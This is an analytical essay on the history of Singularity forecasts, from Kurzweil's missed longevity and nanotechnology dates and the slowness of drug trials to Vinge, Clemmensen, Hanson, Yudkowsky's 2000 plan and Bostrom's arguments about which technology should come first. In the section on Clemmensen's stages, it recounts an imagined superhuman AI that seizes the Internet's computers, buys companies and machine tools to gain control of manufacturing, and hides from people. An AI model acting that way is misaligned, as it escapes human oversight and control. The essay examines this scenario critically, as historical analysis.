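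Kurzweil's deadline was 2021, when the pandemic lowered American life expectancy to 76.4 years, from 77.0 the year before. The years before and after the pandemic give a fairer comparison. American life expectancy at birth was 77.7 years in 2006, 78.8 in 2019 and 79.0 in 2024. For Japanese women, whom Kurzweil used as his example of a long-lived population, it rose from 85.8 years in 2006 to 87.1 in 2024. Both figures rose by an average of less than one month a year between 2006 and 2024.

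Over the twentieth century, American life expectancy had risen by about three and a half months a year. So gains in life expectancy, a measure of how progress benefits people, slowed while Kurzweil's law had the overall rate of progress doubling each decade. *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) found the same slowdown since 1990 in the countries where people live longest.

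Curing diseases would probably extend life less than one might hope, because an adult's risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age. If doctors halved the risk at every age, a 70-year-old would face the risk a 62-year-old faces now, and people would live about eight years longer. Cutting the risk by 90 per cent, a little more than three halvings, would add about 27 years. Kurzweil quoted far larger numbers from Freitas, who estimated that preventing half of medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy to about 150 years, and preventing 90 per cent would extend it beyond 1,000. Life expectancies that long would require stopping ageing itself, so that the risk of death no longer rose with age.

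No drug has yet been shown to do that in people. In a 2009 study, rapamycin, a drug doctors use to prevent transplant rejection, made mice live roughly a tenth longer, and other treatments have worked in mice since. In early 2026 the American company Life Biosciences received permission to begin testing partial reprogramming in patients with two eye diseases. This descendant of Yamanaka's method aims to make old cells behave like young ones. The research is serious, but Kurzweil expected it to be past this stage by about 2010.

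According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. It had not done so by 2024, when he was 76.

### Why cheap sequencing did not bring equally fast cures

Between 2005 and 2022, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of about 26,000. American regulators approved 20 new drugs in 2005 and 50 in 2024, but research spending also grew, so the increase may overstate the industry's progress. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. This exponential decline was as regular as many of the exponential improvements Kurzweil described.

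One reason is that reading DNA is a small part of developing a treatment. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop and researchers spend one of those years on sequencing. If they could sequence instantly, the drug would still take eleven. Most of the remaining time goes on tests in animals and people, and a trial of a treatment for heart disease or ageing has to run long enough for untreated patients to fall ill, however fast computers become.

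Trials are slow, but researchers can't skip them, because most drugs that enter human testing fail. Kurzweil unintentionally gave an example of such a failure. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, he offered Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib as one of thousands of signs that biotechnology was about to flourish. The drug blocks an enzyme that affects cholesterol, and he said an earlier trial had shown that it essentially stopped the artery disease that causes most heart attacks. Pfizer was spending a billion dollars on the final trials.

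Pfizer stopped its trials of torcetrapib in December 2006. In a trial of about 15,000 people, 82 had died while taking the drug, against 51 in the comparison group. Torcetrapib had raised "good" cholesterol by about 70 per cent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by a quarter, as its designers intended, but it also raised blood pressure and disturbed the body's hormones. Knowing the drug's exact target had not allowed anyone to predict its effect on a whole person. Several companies later tried other drugs against the same enzyme, and at least two of those also failed in large trials.

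Sickle cell disease shows a different obstacle. In 1956 Vernon Ingram traced it to a single change in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Few diseases have a simpler genetic cause, yet the first gene-editing treatment arrived 67 years later. Doctors had to find a way to change the DNA of living cells in the right tissue without harming other cells. The treatment, Casgevy, avoids part of the problem by removing the patient's blood-forming cells and editing them in a laboratory. The patient then has chemotherapy to clear the old cells from the bone marrow before the edited ones go back in. Casgevy costs about $2 million in the United States.

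Most successes so far have been in parts of the body that are easy to reach. Doctors can take blood cells out, and they can inject treatments directly into the eye. The liver absorbs tiny droplets of fat from the blood, which is how the baby treated in Philadelphia in 2025 received his gene editing. Nobody has an equally good way to reach most of the cells in a brain or a heart.

Common diseases also have more complicated causes than sickle cell disease. Hundreds of genetic differences each slightly alter a person's risk of diabetes or heart disease, and diet, smoking and luck also affect it. Cheap sequencing allowed scientists to discover this, which made the problem look harder. When a single gene causes a disease, treatments can work very well, but they can take decades to develop. Researchers found the gene for cystic fibrosis in 1989, and a drug combination that helps the great majority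 of patients reached the market in 2019.

Kurzweil sometimes credited his law with changes that had other causes. He called AIDS drugs an information technology because their price had dropped from $30,000 per patient per year to about $100 in poor countries. Better drugs account for some of the improvement, but the price fell largely because Indian manufacturers began selling cheap copies in 2001 and campaigners forced the original companies to compete.

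### What Kurzweil kept and what he moved

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and the interviews around it, Kurzweil kept his dates for AI and moved the others.

| | Forecasts of 2005–2006 | Forecasts of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 2029 |
| A year of life gained for each year lived | 2021 | 2029 to 2035 |
| Nanobots in the bloodstream | 2020s | 2030s |
| The Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |

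Kurzweil told Science Friday that longevity escape velocity would come between 2029 and 2035, while Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) gives the book's date as 2030. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he said roughly 2032. The forecast has slipped by eight to fourteen years in the eighteen years since 2006, which is less than the time elapsed, but nothing in the record of life expectancy suggests that escape velocity is getting closer.

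He also said in 2024 that scientific progress was already giving people back about four months of life for each year they lived. The national figures show a gain of about one month per year. Part of the difference may come from how life tables work. An American who survives from 70 to 71 loses only about eight months of expected remaining life, even if medicine does not improve, because that person did not die at 70. Anyone who compared remaining life expectancy at the two ages could mistake the other four months for progress.

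It would be hard to tell quickly whether escape velocity had arrived. Researchers have developed "epigenetic clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. A review, *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil* (2024), criticizes Kurzweil for not explaining how such clocks might confirm the forecast. Researchers would first have to show that a treatment that lowers a person's epigenetic age also makes people live longer, which takes years.

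Kurzweil's dates for nanobots have moved back by up to a decade. According to the review in Business Standard, he now expects them to travel through the capillaries to the brain in the 2030s. That is only slightly later than his original date of about 2030 for nanobots in the brain. The medical nanobots he predicted for the 2020s have been delayed more, and 2025, his date for the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology, has passed without an assembler.

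Together these changes move AI from last to first. In 2005 Kurzweil put genetics first, nanotechnology second and AI third. He now expects AI to surpass people at every skill by 2029, medicine to reach longevity escape velocity at about the same time or soon after, and nanobots to follow. He once expected biotechnology to conquer most diseases by about 2020 on its own, but he now expects AI to do it by simulating biology so well that researchers can test treatments on a computer.

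This argument improves on the old one by addressing the slowest step, human trials. If simulations could replace most of them, progress on cures might keep pace with computing. But to replace the torcetrapib trial, a simulation would have had to predict the drug's harm, and regulators still require tests in people. The new dates for medicine therefore depend on AI arriving on time and modeling the human body well enough that doctors no longer need to wait to see how a drug affects patients.

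## One breakthrough that brings the others with it

By 2024 Kurzweil was relying on AI to produce cures he had once expected biologists to find without it. Several writers had already gone much further in the 1990s. They thought the first technology to create a greater-than-human mind would bring all the others with it almost at once, because the new mind would finish the remaining research. On this view, it mattered which technology created the mind, but hardly mattered whether nanotechnology was ahead of gene therapy.

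### Vinge's four routes

The four routes Vinge listed in 1993 were AI, networks that "wake up", close human-computer interfaces and biological enhancement. Nanotechnology was not among them. Vinge admired Drexler's work, but he thought new wealth without superhuman minds would not amount to a Singularity. He still thought so in 2008, when he told an interviewer that runaway progress would probably not happen unless people made, or became, something smarter than human (Orban, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*).

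Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that everything else would follow quickly. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads, while natural selection tests a design by letting an animal live or die. Machines that ran such tests even faster would bring a similar jump, and inventions that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably arrive within the next century. He thought the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers, who would believe they were only adjusting the settings of a program that had never worked.

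Vinge suspected that the easiest route was what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people more capable. Humans already have working minds, so adding to one ought to be easier than building another. He thought a scientist with a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and thought the Internet was advancing faster than anything else on his list of projects. Connecting computers directly to the brain looked harder. A link carrying 100 bits per second would help some stroke patients. Tapping the optic nerve might provide a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely.

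For some years, a good chess player working with a computer could beat the best programs playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human partner added almost nothing. If other kinds of work go the same way, amplified people would stay ahead of AI only briefly.

### Clemmensen's hours and weeks

Dan Clemmensen, a member of the Extropians list, tried to describe the first days of the Singularity. In *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), he considered four possible triggers.

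- Assemblers could copy themselves and then build almost unlimited computing power. He thought they would set off the Singularity through those computers before anything else they made could do so.
- Genetic engineers could try to breed cleverer people, though he did not see how anyone could do it quickly. They might instead grow an enormous living computer.
- Neural implants could link brains to computers. This would help only if the brain had untapped abilities that a better connection would release, which he considered unproven.
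- AI researchers had been disappointed by their older methods, but newer ones, such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, might succeed.

Any of these might work, but Clemmensen preferred a partnership between one or more people and a computer system. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computers stored, searched and calculated. He preferred this mainly because AI still needed breakthroughs in understanding the mind, whereas programmers could improve a partnership a little at a time and sell each improvement. He imagined software that turned information into a moving three-dimensional scene, like the video game *Doom*, controlled with a joystick and a microphone. Existing screens were probably good enough, but the software would be hard to write.

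Once the partnership became slightly better at inventing things than the cleverest human, he expected three stages.

1. It rewrites its own software until it is making the best possible use of every computer on the Internet. This takes a few hours at most.
2. It gains control of machinery by buying into suitable companies, ordering automated machine tools, and using those to build more. Planners of human ability would need between a few days and three weeks. A superhuman one might need only hours.
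3. It builds assemblers, either directly or with better tools that it makes first. Clemmensen thought that nobody could predict what happened after that.

The resulting intelligence could develop every other technology on the list whenever it liked. He wrote that if it let people live but hid from them at first, they would see all the technologies mature at the same time and have no way of knowing which had come first.

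Clemmensen gave no calculation for his estimates of hours and weeks, and rough figures suggest they were too short. In early 1996 about ten million computers were connected to the Internet. If each ran at a hundred million instructions per second, together they could run 10¹⁵ per second, which is ten human brains by Moravec's estimate but only a twentieth of one by Kurzweil's. Even perfect software might therefore have soon reached the limits of this hardware. The second stage is harder to believe. In the United States a public offer for a company's shares must stay open for twenty business days, which is longer than his three weeks, and factories often take months to deliver a machine tool. A clever buyer could avoid some of this delay by dealing privately or by ordering from firms with spare capacity, but it would still have to wait for the machines to be built.

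Clemmensen predicted in 1996 that the Singularity would come within ten years. In 2002 he warned other members of the list to be careful with that date, because it was arbitrary.

### Minds that bring tools, and tools that bring minds

Clemmensen had lost his essay by then, but the Australian writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it again. Broderick called the Singularity "the Spike", after the shape of the curve on a graph of progress. In *Tearing Toward the Spike*, a conference paper from 2000, he listed six ways to reach it:

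- computers reach human-level AI and then redesign themselves;
- computers add directly to the abilities of human brains;
- neuroscientists learn to upload people;
- the Internet and better software make small groups much cleverer, or the network itself wakes up;
- engineers progress from tiny machines to assemblers;
- genetics leads to longer lives and eventually to enhanced people.

He also allowed for futures with no Spike, in which civilisation collapses, progress continues at its usual pace, or AI reaches the human level and stops there.

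Unlike Vinge, Broderick counted assemblers as a separate route. Bostrom had explained in 1998 why that route might be slower. He thought a superintelligence could quickly develop nanotechnology. Nanotechnology could also lead to superintelligence by providing powerful enough computers, but people would still have to write the software or upload a brain, which might take a few years. Until then, they would have to design every complicated machine themselves. In his reply, Vinge agreed that nanotechnology alone would not bring about a Singularity. He expected tools and design problems to become so complex that progress would level off.

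AI, or some other way of raising intelligence, is therefore the more powerful first step, even if assemblers are easier to build. A superhuman mind would develop the tools quickly, while using the tools to create such a mind would take longer.

### Can a faster mind hurry the rest of the world?

Robin Hanson organised the most thorough criticism of these ideas. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and the Extropians list then argued about it for two weeks. Hanson thought the central issue was speed. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected it to take only a few years.

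Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, doubted that superhuman intelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI. He pointed out that people have human-level intelligence and have not yet made anything smarter, and he saw no reason why an AI should do better.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that an AI could rewrite its own program, which people cannot do with their brains. Each gain in intelligence would help it make the program more efficient, which would make it more intelligent again. If each gain leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or twice the first gain, and the AI gets stuck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the AI keeps improving until it meets some other limit. Yudkowsky expected an AI to get stuck below the human level for a while, then shoot past it once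 it understood its own design. He admitted that More could be right and that progress might stall at the human level, but he thought any such stall would last ten years at most.

More wrote that even a superhuman mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results to find out how the world works. Vinge referred him to the analogy with evolution, in which simulations take over from slow trials in the real world. Hanson objected that progress had not historically kept pace with the speed of thought. It had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, but had hardly accelerated in the twentieth century while computers became vastly faster. In the exchange that Finney and colleagues preserve, Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking to make a difference.

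Finney's reply is reasonable, but it does not show that simulations can replace experiments. A program can predict the result of an experiment only if somebody already knows enough about the system to write the program. In 2006 nobody knew enough about the human body to simulate the harm that torcetrapib was doing to patients. A smarter scientist would choose better experiments, learn more from each and so need fewer, but in a study of aging, the mice would still take just as long to grow old.

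According to More, manufacturing could cause similar delays, because physical change would take time unless advanced robots and nanotechnology arrived before the superintelligence. Yudkowsky believed that the superintelligence could develop the nanotechnology using equipment that laboratories already had. As he understood it, once somebody had solved certain research problems, such as protein folding, a scanning tunnelling microscope or a machine that makes proteins to order would be enough to produce the first self-copying device. He expected a mind about five times as capable as a human to solve those problems, use the results to build faster computers, and soon become billions of times as capable. In another message he estimated that the Singularity would come between one hour and one year after the first such AI.

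The argument for a sudden change depends heavily on this claim. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not visualise nanotechnology and was taking Drexler's word for it. In return, he offered to reassure Drexler that somebody would be able to program such fast computers.

AI can now predict the shapes of most natural proteins, but nobody has built a self-copying machine out of proteins, so protein folding was evidently not the last obstacle. Yudkowsky could answer that the rest of the design also needs a superhuman mind. But if Smalley was right that very few reactions work when a machine pushes molecules together, even a superhuman mind might have to build ordinary factories and wait for them.

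A superhuman mind would also need supplies. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected superhuman beings to keep depending on everyone else for necessities. Vinge replied that they would soon have their own infrastructure. Anders Sandberg asked how large a group must be to keep developing technology without outside help, since a project may need specialists in many fields. He guessed somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy. One mind might learn all the specialities, but until it had assemblers it would still need mines, power stations and chip factories.

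Hanson's own objection, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), concerned investment. He argued that growth is usually slow because people prefer to spend much of what they have now instead of investing it. If investments paid far better, people would invest almost everything they owned, and only the world's total wealth would limit growth. Historical trends suggested that this might happen in about 150 years. A new technology could make it happen sooner only by greatly raising returns on investment across nearly the whole economy, which a brilliant invention in one industry would not do. He later wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that a spectacular improvement in one part of a complex device usually improves the whole only slightly. Vinge expected new infrastructure to be so much better and so easy to install that owners would have to abandon the old,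 whatever they had spent on it.

Some of the disagreement was about what counts as fast. Finney suggested that computers would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades. Hanson replied that the economy might then double every two years, but he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge. Doubling every two years means growth of 41 per cent a year, and the world economy at the time took about fifteen years to double. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30 per cent a year, so Hanson's cautious alternative would qualify.

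Hanson told the list that he had never said a Singularity would not happen, only that its supporters had not explained what it was or made a coherent case for it. He already had his own argument for one. As Finney described it, the time the world economy takes to double had fallen in a few fairly distinct steps, which suggested a Singularity some time in the next century. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's later estimate that a transition like the last two would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, so that the economy would double in a week to a month. Starting from a doubling time of fifteen years, though, that speed-up gives three weeks to three months. The estimate is close to Clemmensen's timescale, but Hanson based it on the history of whole economies rather than on what one mind could do.

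### A staircase or a sudden cluster

People following the news would see different things depending on who was right.

| View | Before the first superhuman mind | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged order, as in Kurzweil's 2005 scheme | Cures and then assemblers come into use, years apart | AI is the last major step |
| Convergence | All the technologies speed up together | They mature at about the same time |
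| One breakthrough | Each field moves at its own pace, perhaps very slowly | The missing technologies arrive together, within hours, weeks or a year |
| More's "surge" | Each field moves at its own pace | The others arrive sooner than they would have, but separately, over years or decades |

Slow progress in nanotechnology is evidence against Kurzweil's staircase but not against a single breakthrough, because Vinge, Clemmensen and Yudkowsky did not need nanotechnology to make any progress before the superhuman mind arrived. Their view is compatible with decades of no progress, so it is a weak forecast until that mind exists, but quite a strong one afterwards. If a superhuman AI had been at work for several years and people still had no assemblers and no cure for ageing, Yudkowsky's limit of one year would be wrong and More's surge would look more likely.

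This test requires a clear starting date. Clemmensen defined intelligence as technical creativity and thought a mind slightly more creative than any human would be enough. A machine that surpassed every mathematician but could not run a laboratory would only partly meet his definition, and people could argue for years about whether the starting date had passed.

Vinge suggested some earlier signs to watch for. One was lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving between industries. Another concerned software. He imagined a rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then improve software by the same fixed amount, so computers a thousand times as powerful would bring only about ten such improvements. Large software projects would keep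 failing, and no superhuman mind would appear. In 1998 he ranked this failure to manage complexity as the second most likely outcome, after a very sudden Singularity in a widely distributed system. In 2007 he described a version in which bad software also prevents nanotechnology from being built.

He thought the Singularity was more likely if engineers stopped specifying everything a large system did and used less predictable methods borrowed from biology. In that case, he wrote, biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems within ten or fifteen years. The deep learning boom, in which engineers train large neural networks on examples instead of writing out the rules, began fourteen years later, in about 2012.

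## Treating nanotechnology as a deadline for AI

Yudkowsky thought that people who had assemblers but no superhuman AI would soon destroy themselves. It therefore mattered a great deal to him when people could invent assemblers unaided, even if a superhuman AI would quickly invent them. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published on 1 January 2000, treats the expected arrival of nanotechnology as the deadline for building an AI. He told the Extropians list that the target was 2010, if work started soon.

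Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the order in which AI and nanotechnology would arrive. In November 1996 he expected faster computers to bring the Singularity in about 2025, before nanotechnology became familiar. Others had been arguing about the order for longer. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* says the question had come up at the institute's meetings since its first conference.

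### CRNS time

Yudkowsky compared technologies using what he called "Current Rate No Singularity" (CRNS) time. A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if work continued at the current pace and none of the other technologies arrived first and sped it up. The following dates are his best guesses, and he mostly did not explain how he got them.

| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
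| Adults with brains re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People enhanced as children start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

CRNS dates deliberately ignore how one technology could speed up another. The date for AI is for AI developed without nanocomputers, and the date for uploading is for uploading without molecular machines to scan the brain. Suppose nanotechnology had arrived in 2010 and AI had followed in 2012, running on nanocomputers. The CRNS date of 2020 for AI could still have been right, because it was an estimate of when AI would arrive without that help. Only the earliest date in the table is also an ordinary forecast, because the first technology to arrive gets no help from the others.

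Yudkowsky did explain how he reached that earliest date, the one for nanotechnology. He started from Drexler's 1995 estimate in Wired, which was 2015, then took other experts' guesses into account and adjusted for progress since then. This gave nanotechnology a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2012, a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. Reports of breakthroughs and large new investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier, but he did not give new ranges to go with it.

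In 1995 Drexler put nanotechnology twenty years away. Five years later Yudkowsky put it ten years away, so in effect he judged that researchers had done ten years' work in five. Some of the investment that impressed him may have gone to nanotechnology in the broad sense rather than to assemblers. His 95 per cent range was also narrow for a guess based on other people's guesses, and it excluded 2025, the date given by one of the five researchers in Wired.

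### Why nanotechnology was expected to bring war

Yudkowsky had told the list in January 1999 that nuclear deterrence would not work with nanotechnology. He argued that nanoweapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, their developers could hide the work for longer, and a country would gain more by using them, especially if it used them first. A nuclear power that saw a rival about to acquire them might therefore attack while it still could.

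He took much of this from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud in the Foresight Institute's archives. Gubrud argued that if AI automated military production, evenly matched rivals would each feel pressure to rearm first. Once their forces faced each other at close range at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage.

Billy Brown, another member of the list, answered that even a full nuclear war would not end civilisation. He thought it would set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, before people went on to reach the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that the survivors might not do any better the second time, since he guessed that the industry needed for nanotechnology would recover sooner than the Internet. He also rejected Drexler's idea of defensive nanomachines, writing that they might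 stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to weapons designed to beat them.

Yudkowsky admitted in the plan that he found the descent into war hard to picture. He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what each would make possible, or how long the software would take. He still wrote that his projection of the future, if nobody intervened, "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". Gubrud's paper gave him good reason to expect a dangerous arms race, but he had much less reason to expect extinction.

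His argument also depended on nanotechnology becoming powerful quickly without help from AI. In *No nanotech before AI* (Fabulich, 2000), Dan Fabulich, a member of the list with a Yale email address, doubted that it would. He pointed out that builders already have machines that can lift and place every part of a skyscraper, yet nobody can unload a pile of steel and concrete and tell robots to put one up. Engineers with an assembler could likewise move molecules, but they would still have to work out every step of building anything large, which might take a century. An AI could work out those steps for them, so AI would be the technology that made nanotechnology useful. If so, nanotechnology could not become powerful before AI, and the two were not in a race.

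The next day Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that perhaps teams of engineers would have to assemble anything complicated by hand, and the first products would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, with prices falling about tenfold each year. At that rate, the price would take six to nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram, gradual enough for an economy to adapt. But he still expected war. He thought that even a country that could automatically make only raw diamond would have better fighter jets than anyone else, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow soon afterwards.

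This forecast was more careful than the one in the plan. If nanotechnology arrives over the course of a decade, governments have time to notice and negotiate, and it is no longer clear when AI has to be ready.

### Twenty years of work in ten

The plan follows from three of the CRNS dates: 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. Yudkowsky thought it basically impossible for uploading to come before nanotechnology, because it was thirty years behind and hard to speed up. AI was only ten years behind and needed mainly programmers, who were easier to add than laboratories. He therefore chose AI and set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005.

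At the current rate, AI was twenty years away. People would have to work twice as fast on average to finish by 2010, and four times as fast to finish by 2005. Yudkowsky doubted that a private team could do this. His model was the growth of the Web, where a few people had designed the basic standards and millions had supplied the content.

He wanted volunteers to write the core of an AI as open-source software. Early versions would help programmers find mistakes in their code. Companies would save money by using it, and the industry that grew up around it would pay for further improvements. Eventually the work would produce a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, which would run on rented supercomputers. A non-profit institute would coordinate everything. He estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the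 project going for three years.

Software that helps programmers did become one of AI's first large markets about twenty years later, but it came from training neural networks, not from the hand-designed mind Yudkowsky had planned. He gave up most of the plan within months. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that much of the document was obsolete and that better ideas about seed AI might let a small private team build one without an industry or open-source volunteers.

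### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky thought the deadline might be 2005. He called meeting that deadline possible but very unlikely, so he also planned for failure.

- Engineers would design "survival stations" in advance, ready to launch into space as soon as nanotechnology made them possible. Each had to support people indefinitely, hold enough of them to found a new population, and stay out of the line of fire. Their purpose was to save the species, even if most individuals died.
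- Programmers would write a "brute-force" seed AI but not run it until they could get nanocomputers. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities.
- If that failed, doctors would attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons to make the person clever enough to finish the AI. Yudkowsky saw that this might come too late, since machines that can work safely inside a body are harder to build than weapons.
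- In case of nuclear war, somebody would store what people knew about AI and computers where it was likely to survive, perhaps in Australia.

He also wanted to make friends at nanotechnology companies such as Zyvex, so that his side would hear of a breakthrough early and could use it.

Yudkowsky considered the brute-force AI the best of these. He expected nanocomputers to be one of the first products of nanotechnology, so the dangerous period between nanotechnology and the Singularity might be short. As evidence that brute force can replace intelligence, he wrote that Deep Blue examined two billion moves a second against Garry Kasparov's two. The true figure for Deep Blue was about 200 million, which still supports his point. The comparison is a weak guide, however, because a program that rewrites itself lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of chess. He left open whether brute force could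 reach human intelligence.

### A choice between two actions

Yudkowsky called his way of making these decisions "navigation". The navigator estimates how each action would change the probabilities of possible futures, multiplies each probability by the value of that future, and picks the action with the highest total. The plan illustrates this with two invented actions, which we can call A and B.

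| | Nanowar | Singularity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action B | 20% | 45% | 35% |

Action B makes nanowar less likely, but it also makes the Singularity slightly less likely. Let *S* be how good the Singularity would be and *N* how bad nanowar would be, both compared with a future that has neither. Then:

- A is worth 0.50*S* − 0.30*N*.
- B is worth 0.45*S* − 0.20*N*.
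- B is worth more than A by 0.10*N* − 0.05*S*.

That difference is positive only when *N* is greater than half of *S*, so B is better only if the harm from nanowar is more than half as large as the benefit of the Singularity. Someone who considers the two equally large should choose B, which scores 0.25 against 0.20, but someone who thinks the benefit is three times as large as the harm should choose A.

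This calculation treats "neither" as a lasting outcome, but Yudkowsky thought civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out. If he was right, the futures in the last column would eventually end in one or the other. If a fraction *q* of them reach the Singularity, A leads there with probability 0.50 + 0.20*q* and B with probability 0.45 + 0.35*q*. B is better whenever *q* is more than one third, however good or bad the two outcomes are.

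In 1999 Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If *q* is 30 per cent, A succeeds 56 per cent of the time and B 55.5 per cent, which is too close to choose between them. He would probably have agreed, because he wrote that he never did the arithmetic himself and that navigation was the wrong tool when small changes in the estimates changed the answer.

Both versions of the calculation count every Singularity as a success. They have no column for an AI that kills everyone.

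### Which should come first?

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, did include that danger and still wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology. He argued for "differential technological development", which meant trying to speed up technologies that protect against other technologies and slow down dangerous ones. He thought superintelligence was worth having early because it could advise on policy and would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Superintelligence had its own risks, but people would have to face them eventually, and having nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. However, nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so Bostrom allowed that it might be better to have it first if an uploaded person would be a safer superintelligence than an AI.

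Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology and AI each have a 40 per cent chance of ending humanity if people face them without help. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance of survival is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. If AI comes first, goes well and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, their chance is 60 per cent. The Foresight Institute offers a friendlier version of the same idea, in which guns might help children lost in a wood full of wolves, but an adult would help them more.

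The argument's main weakness is that these numbers are based on AI being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If hurrying to build AI before nanotechnology raises its danger from 40 per cent to 65, people's chance of survival falls to 35 per cent, slightly worse than if nanotechnology had come first. Bostrom was right that people would have to face the risks of superintelligence at some point, but it doesn't follow that they should face them early, because they might be better prepared later.

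Yudkowsky returned to the question in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). By then he was writing about "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals stay good for people even as it improves itself. He greatly preferred that Friendly AI come before nanotechnology. He thought it would help people a great deal in dealing with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would make Friendly AI easier to build.

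He also asked what anyone could do to change the order in which the technologies arrived. A small group can speed up a technology it likes, he wrote, but slowing one down takes a large political movement, and stopping one usually takes everyone's agreement. He worried about plans to build defences against nanoweapons before the weapons themselves, because attacking tends to be easier than defending, as with guns, which existed for centuries before bulletproof vests.

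He kept the same order as in 2000 but reversed his view of nanocomputers. In the plan, he considered a brute-force AI running on nanocomputers the best hope if nanotechnology came first. In the chapter, he considered any increase in computing power harmful, because it lets people build an AI with less understanding but doesn't help them make it Friendly. He joked that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. By this standard, running a brute-force AI, his earlier fallback, would be close to the worst use of a nanocomputer.

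### The failed forecast and its critics

Yudkowsky's 95 per cent range ended in 2020 without an assembler. His forecast, given in CRNS time, assumed that no other technology in his table would arrive before then and change the result, and that work would continue at the pace he saw in 2000. The first assumption held. His defenders could say that the second did not, but the miss was a mistake in the forecast as well as bad luck, because he had counted rising investment as a reason to bring the date forward and that investment did not produce assemblers.

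Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, used this failure in an argument about AI in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought too many people were adopting Yudkowsky's view that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, simply because Yudkowsky held it. He collected Yudkowsky's predictions that he considered dramatic and overconfident, beginning with nanotechnology.

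Garfinkel quoted an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999. It mentions a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which projected that they would reach single atoms in about 2035. Yudkowsky dismissed the graph because it predated the scanning tunnelling microscope. He reported that Drexler was now saying 2013, and himself guessed "no later than 2010". Garfinkel understood this fear of nanotechnology to be a large part of why the Singularity Institute was founded. He next cited the institute's own forecast that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably in about 2008 or 2010.

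Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad predictions and expected a complete record to look better. He saw about a 50 per cent chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. Yudkowsky was also only about twenty at the time and, according to a New Statesman profile (2025), had educated himself since a burnout at eleven ended his ordinary schooling. Garfinkel still thought the example informative because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's later position, which was also an unusually confident prediction that a new technology would soon end the world.

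One reader replied that this was like judging a person by an old school essay. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The same reader added that the institute had called its date for AI "only a guess", and that people who recognise their mistakes deserve more trust. Another reader answered that disowning a prediction does not remove it from a forecaster's record, and asked where Yudkowsky had explained what he learned from this one.

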